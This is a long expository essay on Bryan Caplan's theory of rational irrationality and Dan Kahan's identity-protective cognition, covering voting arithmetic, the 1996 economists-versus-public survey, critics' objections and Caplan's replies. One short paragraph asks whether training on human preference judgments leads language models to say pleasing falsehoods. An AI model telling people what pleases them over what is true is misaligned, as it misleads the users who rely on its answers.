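# Rational irrationality and identity-protective cognition: false beliefs when error costs nothing

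## Why a false belief can cost its holder nothing

Rational irrationality and identity-protective cognition are two theories of why people who reason well about their own affairs hold on to false beliefs about politics and other public questions. A woman buying a washing machine, for example, reads reviews, compares prices in several shops and does not care where the factory is, since she would pay for a bad choice herself. On election day she votes for a tariff on foreign washing machines. She is certain that it will make the country richer, though she has never looked up what earlier tariffs did, and she is annoyed rather than curious when a friend tells her that most economists disagree. She is no less clever when she votes, but other people pay for nearly all of her mistake.

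Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, built the theory of rational irrationality on that difference. He wrote in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that a shopper's mistake about what to buy harms the shopper, while a voter's mistake about policy harms everyone. He adds that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, whatever the evidence, and that many take comfort or pride in blaming foreigners for trouble at home. If both points hold, people should indulge in pleasant errors more when those errors harm them less, a relation Caplan draws as a demand curve. He admires free markets, and most of his examples of popular error are views hostile to trade and markets. A reader who thinks better of tariffs than he does can substitute another belief without weakening the argument.

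### Who pays for the error

The private cost of an error is the harm a false belief does to the person who holds it. The social cost is the harm it does to everyone, including the holder. Caplan illustrates the difference with air pollution. A driver might pay a tenth of a cent to avoid breathing her own exhaust, so that is her private cost. If the exhaust also reaches 999,999 other people who mind it as much as she does, the social cost is $1,000. If all million people drive, the total damage is $1 billion, or $1,000 per person, but a driver who leaves her car at home spares herself only a tenth of a cent of it.

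Votes work the same way. Suppose the better of two policies is worth D dollars more to a voter, and her chance of casting the deciding vote is p. Backing the worse policy costs her p times D on average. Caplan gives the example of a thousand Robinson Crusoes who vote on whether to bar a thousand Fridays from farming. The Crusoes like to think that only Europeans understand agriculture. They are wrong, and the ban would cost each Crusoe $1,000. Each has a 0.1% chance of breaking a tie, so voting for the ban costs him an expected $1. If 501 of them are willing to give up that dollar to keep their belief, the ban passes and the thousand Crusoes lose $1 million between them. In a national election, p is so small that Caplan rounds the private cost to zero.

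That dollar counts only the voter's own loss. A Crusoe who cared about the other 999 people as much as himself would count an expected loss of $1,000, which is 0.1% of $1 million. Caplan holds that voters mostly support what they believe is good for the country, not what benefits them financially. His theory therefore requires voters who wish others well but are careless about checking whether their vote would help. Such people are easy to imagine, since wishing others well is pleasant and checking takes time. But whether they are common is a question about human psychology that the arithmetic does not settle.

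Even in groups much smaller than an electorate, a person's false belief can do more harm than he bears himself. When a hiring committee picks the worse candidate, every member suffers, but each had only a small influence on the choice and bears only a share of the harm from his own misjudgment.

Other errors are harmless to the believer because the belief guides no action. Someone who agrees with Bishop Ussher that the earth was created in 4004 B.C. still drives to work, eats lunch and watches television, just as he would if he thought the planet was much older. By contrast, a shopper who thinks oranges cost a dollar when they cost 50 cents buys too few every week until he finds out. Some beliefs, such as the belief that one can outrun a cheetah, would be deadly to act on, but the occasion almost never comes. The harm also depends on who holds the belief. Most people could think the American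 Civil War came before the Revolution and live no worse for it, but a history student could fail an exam over it and a history professor could lose his reputation.

The professor's trouble comes from his colleagues. Caplan notes that a man alone on a desert island can safely hold any view of history. If a second castaway arrives, the first man may lose some respect, and with it some cooperation, for holding an odd view. But "the danger is deviance, not error", because if everyone else on the island holds the bizarre view, the one who rejects it loses standing even though he is right. Social pressure therefore pushes people towards the truth only where their neighbours already believe it.

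Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale Law School, argues that Americans divide so sharply over climate change and similar risks because people protect their standing in a group. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs prevailing in one's group. His best-known example, from *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012), a column in *Nature*, is a barber in a rural South Carolina town. Nothing the barber does as a consumer or a voter will alter the climate, so a mistake about it does him no harm. But if he asks his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change, he will soon be out of work, as his former congressman Bob Inglis was after proposing such action.

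The barber could keep his job by staying quiet. The example shows that he could lose it for what he says in the shop, but Kahan needs a further argument to show that this risk also shapes what he privately believes.

### Rational by one standard and not by another

Both authors call this conduct rational in the instrumental sense. A person is instrumentally rational to the extent that her actions serve her goals, whatever they are, and epistemically rational to the extent that her beliefs fit the evidence. The tariff voter fails the epistemic standard because she became certain without looking at any evidence, but she may be doing well by the instrumental one. Studying the trade statistics would take an evening and might make her give up a belief she is fond of, and it would bring her no benefit she could notice. Caplan's paradoxical phrase "rational irrationality" means that it is instrumentally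 rational for her to be epistemically irrational.

The distinction also resolves most of a disagreement between Kahan and Caplan. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that the conflict over climate change comes, in a sense, from too much rationality rather than too little. People are very good at extracting from information the meaning it has for their own lives, and for most of them that meaning is social. Caplan welcomed much of Kahan's work but objected to this claim. In a 2016 blog post, *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, he asked why being rational only when it helps your cause should not count as too little rationality. Caplan is right by the epistemic standard, but Kahan is applying the instrumental standard, and only to individuals. He calls the same style of reasoning "collectively disastrous" once a whole society practises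 it. The million drivers are in the same position, since each serves her own goals but all of them breathe the resulting pollution.

### Ignorance or irrationality

Anthony Downs offered a theory of the uninformed voter in the 1950s, long before Caplan. He argued that people stop gathering information when it is no longer worth the effort to them, which is called rational ignorance. Caplan illustrates the reasoning in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* and two companion encyclopedia entries. Suppose an hour spent on politicians' voting records would let you switch to a candidate whose policies are $100 better for you. That hour is worth only $100 times the chance that your vote decides the election, which is next to nothing. Someone who votes at random therefore lives as comfortably as before, though they would soon notice the effects of shopping that way. Americans do know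 little about their government. In figures from the 1990s that Caplan reprints, 52% knew that each state has two senators, and 46% could name their member of Congress.

A person who merely lacks information should err in no particular direction, and errors like these do little damage because they tend to cancel out. If 99 of every 100 voters in a large electorate choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, each candidate gets about 49.5% of the total vote from them, and the informed 1% decide the election. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation. A person who lacks information should also know that she is guessing and hold her opinion tentatively.

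Caplan proposed his theory because, as he argued in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), political and religious beliefs combine low information with systematic bias and high certainty. His evidence for the bias comes from a 1996 survey in which 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans answered the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. Supply and demand was the explanation 89% of the economists gave for that year's jump in oil prices, compared with 26% of the public. The public was also much more pessimistic about foreign trade. Caplan relies on observation for the certainty and gives no counts. He says passionate protectionists can rarely explain comparative advantage, the standard argument that two countries both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

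The survey measures how far people's beliefs are from economists' beliefs, and that gap is an error only if the economists are right. Caplan checked whether economists might be rationalizing their own financial comfort or politics. He found that income had no effect on these beliefs and that the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. This removes two reasons to distrust the economists, but Caplan admits they could still be wrong for some other reason.

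A harder objection is that the public is wrong, but no motive is needed to explain why. Jeffrey Friedman raised it in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006). He recalled a conference where economists wondered why rich countries keep giving foreign aid that the economists considered disastrous, and proposed all sorts of unsavoury motives. Friedman's alternative explanation is plain ignorance. Bennett and Friedman (2008) made the same argument against Caplan's book in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, saying that people are ignorant of economics without ever having chosen to be.

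Ignorance of that kind need not produce random errors. When the right answer is hard to see, most people's first guesses will be wrong in the same direction. A factory that closes because of imports makes the evening news, but savings of a few dollars per household do not, so a person with no feelings about foreigners could conclude that trade makes a country poorer. Caplan himself gives some evidence for the other side when he mentions that, before he studied economics, he too failed to see how artificially high wages could cause unemployment. His survey results also partly support that side. The most educated members of the public were 77% as far from the economists as the average person was, and the least educated were 133% as far. One would expect that pattern if missing knowledge explained part of the gap, although the most educated still had about three quarters of the average person's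 gap.

The direction of the errors therefore cannot show which of the two theories is right. People's certainty is harder to explain by ignorance, and so is their anger, since people who have simply not heard an argument do not usually resent hearing it. Better evidence would come from giving people something to lose by being wrong and seeing whether their beliefs change.

### Two prices at once

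A belief can harm its holder by being wrong or by making her disagree with the people around her. Either harm can be close to zero while the other is large.

| | Dissent is free | Dissent is costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Error is free to the holder** | Which gas makes up most of the air, for almost anyone | Climate change, for the South Carolina barber |
| **Error is costly to the holder** | What is wrong with one's car | Climate change, for a farm adviser in the barber's town |

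Kahan reports that a person of average science comprehension has only about a 20% chance of picking nitrogen from a list as the most common gas in the atmosphere. No one quarrels over this question, and rational ignorance is enough to explain the mistake. Caplan remarks that people don't make enemies by contradicting a friend about her car either. She listens because a wrong diagnosis would mean a second repair bill. On a politically divisive question, however, a barber has every reason to agree with his customers and no selfish reason to check whether they are right.

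The farm adviser is in the most uncomfortable position of the four. Big Think's *Why Smart People Deny Climate Change* observes that agriculture experts, civil engineers and military planners cannot deny the state of the climate, because their jobs require them to know it. An adviser loses clients if she gets the next decade's summers wrong, but she may also lose them if she talks about global warming at the diner. She might plan for hotter summers without using the phrase "global warming".

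Caplan and Kahan differ over errors that have neither material nor social consequences for the person who makes them. Caplan thinks a belief can be comforting or flattering even on a desert island, so he expects bias wherever error does the believer little harm, whether or not anyone else cares what they believe. If loyalty to a group were the only motive, bias should fade once nobody in the group cares about the answer. Either account could explain the woman with the washing machine. In a town that depends on an appliance factory, her view of tariffs keeps her on good terms with her friends. Elsewhere, she may hold it simply because she likes it.

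Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, and a pleasing falsehood can score well with a judge who does not check it. Does this training bias a model's beliefs towards what people want to hear, or does it only teach the model to say what pleases them?

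## Caplan's demand curve for irrationality

Economists explain how many oranges a shopper buys by how much she likes oranges and what they cost, and Caplan explains false beliefs in the same way. A nationalist enjoys thinking that foreign goods are overpriced junk. A surgeon takes pride in thinking that he operates well while drunk. If they act on these beliefs, the nationalist overpays for worse products and the surgeon loses his career. Caplan expects people to indulge less in pleasant beliefs the more they stand to lose, and he draws this relationship as a demand curve for irrationality.

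The quantity on Caplan's graph is the distance between what a person believes and the unbiased belief, so a fully rational person is at zero. The price is the wealth she gives up by moving one step further from the unbiased belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all washing machines last ten years, but the woman who voted for the tariff likes to think that domestic ones last longer. Believing in one extra year gives her patriotic satisfaction worth $30. A second extra year adds $15, a third adds $5, and any more add nothing. If each imaginary year leads her to overpay by $50, she will believe in none. At $20 a year she believes in one, and at $10 she believes in two. When the belief costs her nothing, she believes in three.

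She stops there because a fourth year would add nothing. Caplan calls this the satiation point and compares the voter to a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who eats until he can eat no more. Error therefore has a limit even when it costs nothing, and the limit differs between people. A voter with no feelings about foreign goods gets no pleasure from being wrong about them, just as someone who hates Italian food doesn't eat free pizza.

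Economists expect people to consume more irrationality as its price falls, but they have no general rule for how much more. The demand curve may be nearly flat, so that a small price deters most irrationality, or so steep that only a very high price does. Most economists assume by default what Caplan calls neoclassical demand, a vertical line at zero, which describes a person who wants no irrationality even when it is free. A near-neoclassical curve also runs along the vertical axis at ordinary market prices, but leaves it where the price is almost nothing. A person with this kind of demand looks perfectly rational at work and in shops but is irrational when voting. Caplan thinks the economist Joseph Schumpeter had such people in mind, since Schumpeter complained about voters' illogic but insisted that nobody could seriously question the pressure towards rationality in business. Because the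 two curves coincide at market prices, people's shopping behaviour doesn't show which one they have.

Even in markets, small errors cost people little. Suppose a shopper thinks oranges cost a dollar when they cost 50 cents, and she buys two fewer a week for every ten cents she overestimates the price. She goes without ten oranges that were worth between 50 cents and a dollar to her, so she loses about 25 cents on each, or $2.50 a week. If she had overestimated the price by only ten cents, she would have gone without two oranges and lost about five cents on each, or ten cents a week. An error five times as large costs her 25 times as much, so the contrast between markets and politics should be clearest for large errors.

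The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan had earlier applied the same reasoning about demand to votes instead of beliefs. In their theory of expressive voting, people vote to show loyalty, as football fans cheer for their team. A voter may therefore back a tariff while knowing that it will make the country poorer, whereas Caplan's protectionist believes it will make the country richer. Caplan considers his version more credible in most cases because few protectionists think their policy is harmful, and a voter who saw the harm would stop feeling good about supporting it.

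### What a careless vote costs the voter

Suppose a referendum will decide between two policies, and policy A is worth $10,000 more to a voter than policy B. If she votes for B by mistake, her mistake loses her $10,000 only if everyone else's votes are exactly tied. Caplan points out that even the Florida recounts of 2000 were decided by a few hundred votes, still far more than one. Her expected loss is again p times D, where D is now $10,000.

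Caplan rounds p to zero, but Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated it for the 2008 US presidential election in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, using state-by-state forecasts from the week before. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need its electoral votes to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

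With a $10,000 stake, the average voter's mistake costs her a sixtieth of a cent. In Colorado it costs a tenth of a cent, which is what the driver in Caplan's pollution example would pay to avoid breathing her own exhaust. Most single errors cost even less, because an error costs the voter nothing unless it changes her vote. A voter who overrates tariffs a little may still vote as she would have with accurate beliefs.

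Donald Wittman, an economist who defends the efficiency of democracy, doubted that voters consider their votes so unimportant, because they go to the trouble of voting and seldom waste a vote on a minor party. *Reply to My Critics* (Caplan, 2008) responds that voting in presidential elections takes about an hour every four years, while studying policy could fill all one's waking hours. People may vote out of duty, for entertainment or to avoid their family's reproaches, but Caplan argued that these motives are rarely strong enough to make anyone study. He attributed the shortage of minor-party votes to conformism and to the information about front-runners that voters pick up without effort.

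Caplan also points to poll taxes, which significantly reduced turnout where governments imposed them. He guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars might reduce turnout in a presidential election from 50% to 5%. He argues that people who really thought their vote mattered would pay more. But a $200 fee would keep many poor people at home whatever they believed about p, which weakens the example.

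If voters are careless because p is tiny, people with real influence over policy should be more careful. Bennett and Friedman objected that they often are not, citing Pakistani judges who banned interest payments and a survey of 63 environmentalists, congressional staffers and industry lobbyists in which none could explain economists' standard case for tradable pollution permits. Caplan replied that influential people tend to be rational about whatever affects their careers, and that disagreeing with the public damages a career. A politician who opposes a popular but harmful policy may lose his seat, and an activist who takes economics too seriously may become a pariah.

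That is plausible, but it introduces a second kind of loss. The formula p times D measures what a person loses through a bad policy, whereas the politician in this reply worries about what he loses by dissenting. A powerful person stands to lose more than a voter in both ways. Unless someone measures the two losses separately, Caplan's theory fits a well-informed senator and an ignorant one equally well.

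### Voters who care about other people

The sixtieth of a cent covers only the voter's own $10,000. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008), in *Vote for Charity's Sake*, argued that a vote can be an extremely efficient form of charity, because the winner's policies affect everyone. Gelman (2012), in *why it can be rational to vote*, imagines a candidate who would improve the average American's life by the equivalent of $50. He considers this a reasonable hope, given the size of the federal budget and government decisions on foreign policy, health and the courts. For 300 million people, the improvement is worth $15 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of producing it makes the average vote worth $250 to the country.

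This figure does not shrink towards zero in a large country. *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), a text by one of the three that was reposted on Naked Capitalism, explains why. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people who benefit grows at the same rate, so the product of the two stays about the same. If turnout drops, a tie becomes more likely and each remaining vote is worth more.

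The result depends heavily on how much the better candidate would improve people's lives. In their 2008 article, Edlin and colleagues valued a vote in a battleground state at $30,000 to $50,000 for other people. With a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, this implies that the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to about $1,700 more to each American, instead of $50.

| What the voter counts | Stake | Price of a wrong vote, average voter | Price of a wrong vote, Colorado |
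|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own $10,000 | $10,000 | A sixtieth of a cent | A tenth of a cent |
| $50 for each of 300 million people, in full | $15 billion | $250 | $1,500 |
| The same $50 each, at a thousandth of its value | $15 million | 25 cents | $1.50 |

A wrong vote would cost strangers $250 on average, so someone who cared about them as much as about herself would have a good reason to spend an evening studying trade statistics. Caplan's defenders could answer that hardly anyone is so generous. In an exchange on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, one contributor assumed that voters value a benefit to a fellow citizen at only a thousandth of a benefit to themselves. Another objected that even this modest concern becomes absurd when added up over a whole country, because a voter who would pay $5,000 to secure her own benefit from an election would have to be willing to pay about $1.5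 billion to secure everyone else's.

If people's concern for others does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected, the $250 becomes much smaller. At a thousandth of its value, it is 25 cents. That is still 1,500 times what a selfish voter with $10,000 at stake would lose, but few people would give up an evening for 25 cents.

A second answer works even for very generous voters. A voter judges what is good for the country by her own beliefs, and Naked Capitalism's text concedes, citing Caplan, that the benefit can determine her vote even if she perceives it inaccurately. A woman who is sure that tariffs make everyone richer will feel that she has done 300 million people a favour. Her generosity gives her a reason to vote but does not correct her belief. A bad washing machine would flood her kitchen, but if the tariff passes by a million votes and prices rise, she can blame something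 else, and the tariff would have passed without her anyway.

This is the better answer, but it assumes that she never suspects she might be wrong. A kind person with even a slight doubt would see that she was gambling with other people's money. Caplan calls his well-meaning but careless voters "selfish in an unusual but non-tautologous sense", because they choose beliefs for their own psychological benefit. His theory needs only a little real altruism, since people are more generous when generosity is cheap, and a vote to help the poor costs the voter an expected fraction of a penny. A little altruism fits the 25-cent row of the table much better than the $250 row. Political error then costs most voters very little rather than nothing, which is enough for his argument unless they demand irrationality only when it costs less than 25 cents.

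### The 1996 survey

Voters have little personal reason to avoid errors. The miracle of aggregation makes those errors harmless only if they are random and so cancel out, as Caplan (2007) stresses in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*. If the uninformed 99% of voters favour the worse candidate 51 to 49 instead of voting at random, that candidate gets 50.5% of all votes even when every informed voter opposes him.

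Caplan's main evidence that the public's errors are systematic is the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. In an essay from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, he credits the survey to the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. The economists who took part all specialised in domestic policy. Caplan derives four biases from the differences between the public's answers and the economists'.

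Antimarket bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of markets. When petrol prices rise, people with this bias suppose oil companies have become greedier. Economists assume the companies were just as greedy the year before, and look for a change in supply or demand. Antiforeign bias is a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of dealing with foreigners. Make-work bias is a tendency to judge an economy by its number of jobs instead of its output, so people with this bias want to protect jobs even where fewer workers could do the same work. Pessimistic bias is the belief that the economy is in worse shape than it is and will decline further. Most Americans, for example, thought real incomes had been falling for decades.

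Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that economists' comfortable circumstances do not by themselves explain the gap. When he also controlled for their ideology and party loyalty, the gap, if anything, grew slightly.

A later survey also found a wide gap. The Richmond Fed reports that when Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales put 19 statements to a panel of economists and a sample of the American public, the share who agreed differed by an average of 35 percentage points per statement. Caplan's 1996 result was therefore not an accident of one questionnaire, although the raw difference does not show how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for income or politics.

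### Is the gap large, and is it an error?

Wittman accepted that economists and the public disagree but denied that it matters much. He thought it more important that both groups see something as a problem than that they agree on its size. Caplan replied with an example. Suppose policy can take any value from 0 to 100, economists' preferences are spread evenly from 30 to 80, and the public's from 40 to 100. If a survey offers only 0 and 100 as answers, a majority of each group will choose 100. But the median economist wants 55 and the median citizen wants 70, and politicians competing for the median vote will deliver 70.

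To show that the gap between economists and the public is large, Caplan compared it with the gap between very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On the survey's scale from 0 to 2, the two partisan groups differed by an average of 0.30, while economists and the public differed by 0.52 even after he controlled for their other characteristics. He concluded that economic policy would change more if the median voter thought like an economist than if she moved to the far left or far right.

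Another contributor, Paul Quirk, distrusted that number because ordinary people rate almost every factor as more important than economists do, a habit that would by itself produce a gap on question after question. Caplan allows that Quirk may have a point. For example, the public rated excessive regulation as a more serious problem than economists did, but ranked it sixteenth among 18 problems, while economists ranked it fifth. The public therefore worries too much about regulation if we compare ratings, but too little if we compare rankings. The 0.52 mixes real disagreement with a general habit of calling things serious, so it is too imprecise to support Caplan's conclusion about policy.

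Wittman also suspected that some of these economic opinions really express a dislike of outsiders. A voter who does not want immigrants may say that they damage the economy because that sounds more respectable. Caplan tested this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. On its own, people's left-right ideology predicted how much immigration they wanted. When he added their beliefs about whether immigration helps economic growth, those beliefs were by far the stronger predictor, and the coefficient on ideology fell from 0.066 to 0.043.

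He writes that ideology then lost statistical significance, but the t-statistic in his own footnote is 3.16, well above the usual threshold of about 2. Left-right ideology is also a poor measure of whether someone dislikes immigrants. On his own theory, people believe what they find satisfying, so those who dislike immigrants should also tend to believe that immigrants are bad for growth. Both men would therefore expect the strong correlation he found.

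D. Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi, as Caplan quotes them, argued that the public is not protectionist and is biased only relative to economists, who are even more enthusiastic about trade. When the 1996 survey asked about the economic effects of trade agreements, the public's average answer was 1.33 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). Caplan answered that this is one question among many. In the same survey, 68% saw outsourcing as a major economic problem and 54% thought trade agreements had cost the United States jobs. About two thirds of respondents to the General Social Survey wanted to limit imports to protect the economy. He added that people who underestimate the benefits of trade have antiforeign bias by his definition, even if they don't think trade is harmful. His reply succeeds on that definition, but it makes him more dependent on economists being right about the size of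 the benefits as well as their existence.

Kiewiet and Mattozzi also asked how people could be passionately committed to ideas they know nothing about. Caplan pointed to religion, where belief in the literal truth of the Bible falls by 4.4 percentage points with each extra year of education, and where less educated people are more certain that God exists. They questioned how public opinion could be to blame for a tariff on carbazole violet pigment 23, which hardly any voter has heard of. Caplan replied that voters choose the general policy of protecting American jobs from unfair competition and leave such details to politicians and lobbyists. If the public really wanted free trade, he argued, it could demand a constitutional amendment to guarantee it.

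Some critics rejected the economists as a benchmark altogether. Arjo Klamer asked how their consensus could be the measure of truth when Dutch and American economists disagree, and when Caplan himself rejects his colleagues' view that voters are rational. Caplan answered that the consensus is only presumed to be true, so dissenters bear the burden of proof, and that he had written a book to meet it.

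David Colander objected that economists have no authority over what people should want. But what people want often depends on what they think will happen. In a 1996 Gallup poll that Caplan cites, 81% favoured raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. Only 40% favoured it when asked to suppose that the increase would leave fewer jobs for low-paid workers. The poll shows that a mistake about jobs, in either direction, could change whether a majority supports the increase, though it does not show that jobs would disappear.

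The philosopher Gerald Gaus doubted that experts can predict the effects of policy well enough to be useful. He relied on Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts were very poor. Caplan replied that Tetlock had deliberately left out the easy questions. When a politician proposes to cap the price of petrol at $2 a gallon, an economist can foresee shortages and long queues without calculating exactly how long the queues will be, while many voters do not foresee them at all.

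This defence is convincing for price caps, but less so for questions that depend on magnitudes, and many of the survey's questions are about how serious a problem is. On the fairest reading, the public makes some plain mistakes in a consistent direction, but is less mistaken than the average gap between its answers and the economists' suggests.

### A demand curve needs more than one price

Even if the economists were right on every question, the survey could not confirm the demand curve. Nobody who answered it stood to lose anything by being wrong, so Caplan observed people at only one price, zero. Any number of curves pass through a single point, including a vertical line, which would describe people who are just as biased however much they stand to lose. The survey is evidence that the public errs systematically, but not that its errors respond to price. Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four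 Econ Errors Biases?* suggests calling these mistakes "correlated errors" if they come mainly from ignorance of economics.

The economists in the survey do not provide a reliable second point on the demand curve, because comparing them with the public cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of the penalty for error. An economist who blunders about trade can lose the respect of his colleagues, but he has also studied the subject for years.

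For evidence at other points on the demand curve, Caplan relies on everyday life. His introductory students get angry when he tells them that excessive wages cause unemployment. Yet they do not list a million dollars as their salary requirement on job applications. He infers that they deny the connection when being wrong does them no harm, but recognise it when a job is at stake. Likewise, people who vote to save jobs do not refuse to buy household appliances on the ground that these destroy jobs.

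These examples are suggestive, but they compare different beliefs. A student can know that no employer will pay her a million dollars without having any view on how a higher minimum wage affects national employment. If she has never connected the two, she has not given up a pleasant belief because its price rose. A proper test would raise the price of the same belief, as experimenters do when they pay people for correct answers.

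### Where preferences over beliefs come from

The curve also presupposes that people find some beliefs more pleasant than others. Caplan gives several reasons to think they do. He likes to believe that he is right, and he trusts what other people say about their own feelings. The economist Gary Becker once objected over dinner that you can't believe what people say, but Caplan noticed that Becker still listened when the waiter named the house specialties. Caplan's strongest evidence comes from former communists. Whittaker Chambers wrote that he broke with the party "slowly, reluctantly, in agony", and Arthur Koestler compared losing the faith to emotional harakiri. Finally, some mistakes are suspiciously pleasant, as when a man wrongly thinks he is Napoleon but could just as easily have thought he was Napoleon's dishwasher.

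All this supports the idea that such preferences exist, but it doesn't explain why so many people would enjoy the same four errors. In *Humanomics and Rational Irrationality* (2026), Lofthouse looks for the explanation in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Smith held that people naturally sympathise with one another, and more strongly with those close to them than with strangers. Lofthouse argues that these feelings serve families and neighbourhoods well but mislead people about an economy of millions of strangers.

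He applies the idea to each bias in turn. Markets have nobody in charge whose intentions people can approve of, and their losers are easy to see, so people find markets cold and welcome policies designed to help. They sympathise less with people farther away, so they care more about a neighbour who loses his job to imports than about a foreigner who gains one. Work gives people dignity and the respect of others, so saving a job feels right even if the job produces little. Since grief affects people more strongly than joy, they respond more to stories of hardship than to figures showing slow improvement.

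Lofthouse concludes that voters' moral feelings probably make their errors worse than Caplan's theory alone would predict. Edlin and colleagues' work might suggest the opposite, since their voter also cares about other people and so has more to lose by being wrong. On Caplan's graph, this concern raises the price of error, so she indulges in less of it, whereas in Lofthouse's account it makes certain errors more satisfying and moves the whole curve outwards. Which effect is larger depends on whom she cares about. If she gives 300 million people equal weight, the higher price may matter more. If she thinks mainly of the neighbour who lost his job, as Smith would expect, she has a strong reason to favour a tariff and only a weak one to ask what it costs everybody else.

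Lofthouse presents no new data and describes his argument as a preliminary step that others should test. He cites survey research by Jeremy Horpedahl, who found strong support for minimum-wage laws among people on low incomes. Lofthouse regards them as the most likely to bear the costs of such laws, and he takes their support as a sign that people hold morally satisfying beliefs when being wrong has no consequences for them. But people on low incomes are also the ones who would get the raise, so they could support the policy out of ordinary self-interest. Smith's psychology gives the clearest prediction for antiforeign bias, because if sympathy weakens with distance, people will sympathise least with foreigners. The prediction is less clear for antimarket bias, because a voter who sympathises with a laid-off steelworker could sympathise just as naturally with the family next door that cannot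 afford a washing machine after a tariff.

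## Whether a mind can trade truth for comfort

Caplan's demand curve treats a false belief as something people buy, the way a shopper decides whether to buy an orange after looking at it and its price. This is puzzling because a person seems to need to know that a belief is false before she can weigh its comfort against the harm it might do her. Once she knows that, she no longer believes it, so it can't comfort her.

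Caplan admits that his theory can seem an odd explanation of delusion. In its crudest version, a person first works out the truth as well as she can, then purges it from her mind if the psychological benefit of rejecting it exceeds the material loss. He calls this story stilted but thinks people underrate its plausibility. He compares it to doublethink in George Orwell's *1984*, in which party intellectuals alter their own memories and then forget doing so. Few voters can be that skilled at deceiving themselves, so a theory about ordinary voters needs a less demanding mechanism.

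### Rationality on standby

Caplan's preferred version has five steps, and in none of them does a person see the truth clearly and throw it away.

1. On topics where she has no emotional attachment to an answer, she reasons normally.
2. On topics where she does, she keeps a lookout for questions on which a false belief would cost her a lot.
3. If she finds no such cost, she believes whatever makes her feel best.
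4. If the cost is substantial, she disciplines her thinking and becomes more objective.
5. She balances the pain of losing her illusions against the cost of keeping them.

Caplan thinks people take these steps tacitly. A driver takes out her keys, unlocks the door and sits down without spelling out the steps, but if she saw someone tugging at a locked car door, she could easily say which one he had skipped. In the same way, Caplan says, rationality stays on "standby", ready to engage when error becomes dangerous.

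This removes most of the puzzle, because the person keeps track of what she stands to lose rather than what is true. The woman with the washing machine knows that she will pay for repairs if it breaks, even before she has any idea which model is best. She can also know, without reading about tariffs, that her opinion of them will never leave her with a repair bill. Caplan makes a similar point about junk email. People can't be certain that a message is worthless without opening it, but they delete junk email unread because they know roughly what kind of message it is.

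The fifth step brings back a little of the puzzle, because someone who weighs the pain of losing an illusion against the harm of keeping it must already suspect that it is an illusion. But suspecting is much less than knowing, and people often don't investigate their suspicions. A man who fears he has overspent may put off opening his bank statement, and until he opens it he can sincerely hope he is fine.

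Caplan later found some support in psychology. In a 2010 post on the economics site Econlib, he discussed experiments by Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people accept a claim as soon as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Gilbert found that people have difficulty rejecting false claims when they are distracted. Caplan reasoned that if disbelief takes effort, people will make that effort less often when being wrong does them little harm. This explains why careless people are gullible, but not why they prefer pleasant claims. On Gilbert's account, a woman who hears that tariffs enrich the country and then hears that they impoverish it should begin by accepting both. To explain which claim she then rejects, Caplan still has to assume that her feelings influence the choice.

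### Stalin's physicists and the offer of a bet

Caplan illustrates standby rationality with cases from many fields, and the most striking is Stalin's treatment of science. Marxist philosophers called genetics a bourgeois fabrication and complained that relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted Lenin's materialism. Stalin sided with the philosophers on biology. He and other leaders turned the views of Trofim Lysenko, a quack who opposed genetics, into state orthodoxy, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs.

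Physicists fared much better. Some of their rivals tried to copy Lysenko's tactics and planned a conference that would have started a witch hunt, but the authorities abruptly cancelled it. Caplan argues that the decision must have come from Stalin. Lavrentiy Beria, the political head of the Soviet atomic project, had asked its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics really were anti-materialist. Kurchatov replied that if they rejected the theories, they would have to reject the bomb too.

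Stalin was willing to sacrifice almost anything to get the bomb. Lysenko's ideas damaged farming, but that worried Stalin less, because he had already stayed in power through many years of hunger. Caplan concludes that Stalin was a sincere Marxist who became more objective when dogma put his power at risk. Stalin also dropped the Marxist reluctance to use material rewards as incentives, and gave the leading atomic scientists cars and country houses.

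One rival reading is that Stalin never believed the dogma and used it when it suited him. Caplan answers that most of Stalin's biographers consider him power-hungry but fairly sincere. But even a sincere Stalin could have protected the physicists without changing his mind. If he thought it 80% likely that quantum mechanics was nonsense, a 20% chance of getting the bomb would still have mattered more to him than philosophical consistency. Physics and genetics also differed in their evidence, not just their stakes. After Hiroshima everyone could see that the physics worked, while genetics had no demonstration as dramatic.

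Suppose someone insists that poverty in the Third World is sure to get worse over the next decade, and a listener challenges him to bet on it at ten-to-one odds. Most people decline. Caplan accepts that some of them never believed what they said, but he finds it implausible that all of them were insincere. He thinks the offer usually changes people's minds, whether or not they take back their words, because it makes them notice that they could lose money and that they had hardly examined the belief before adopting it.

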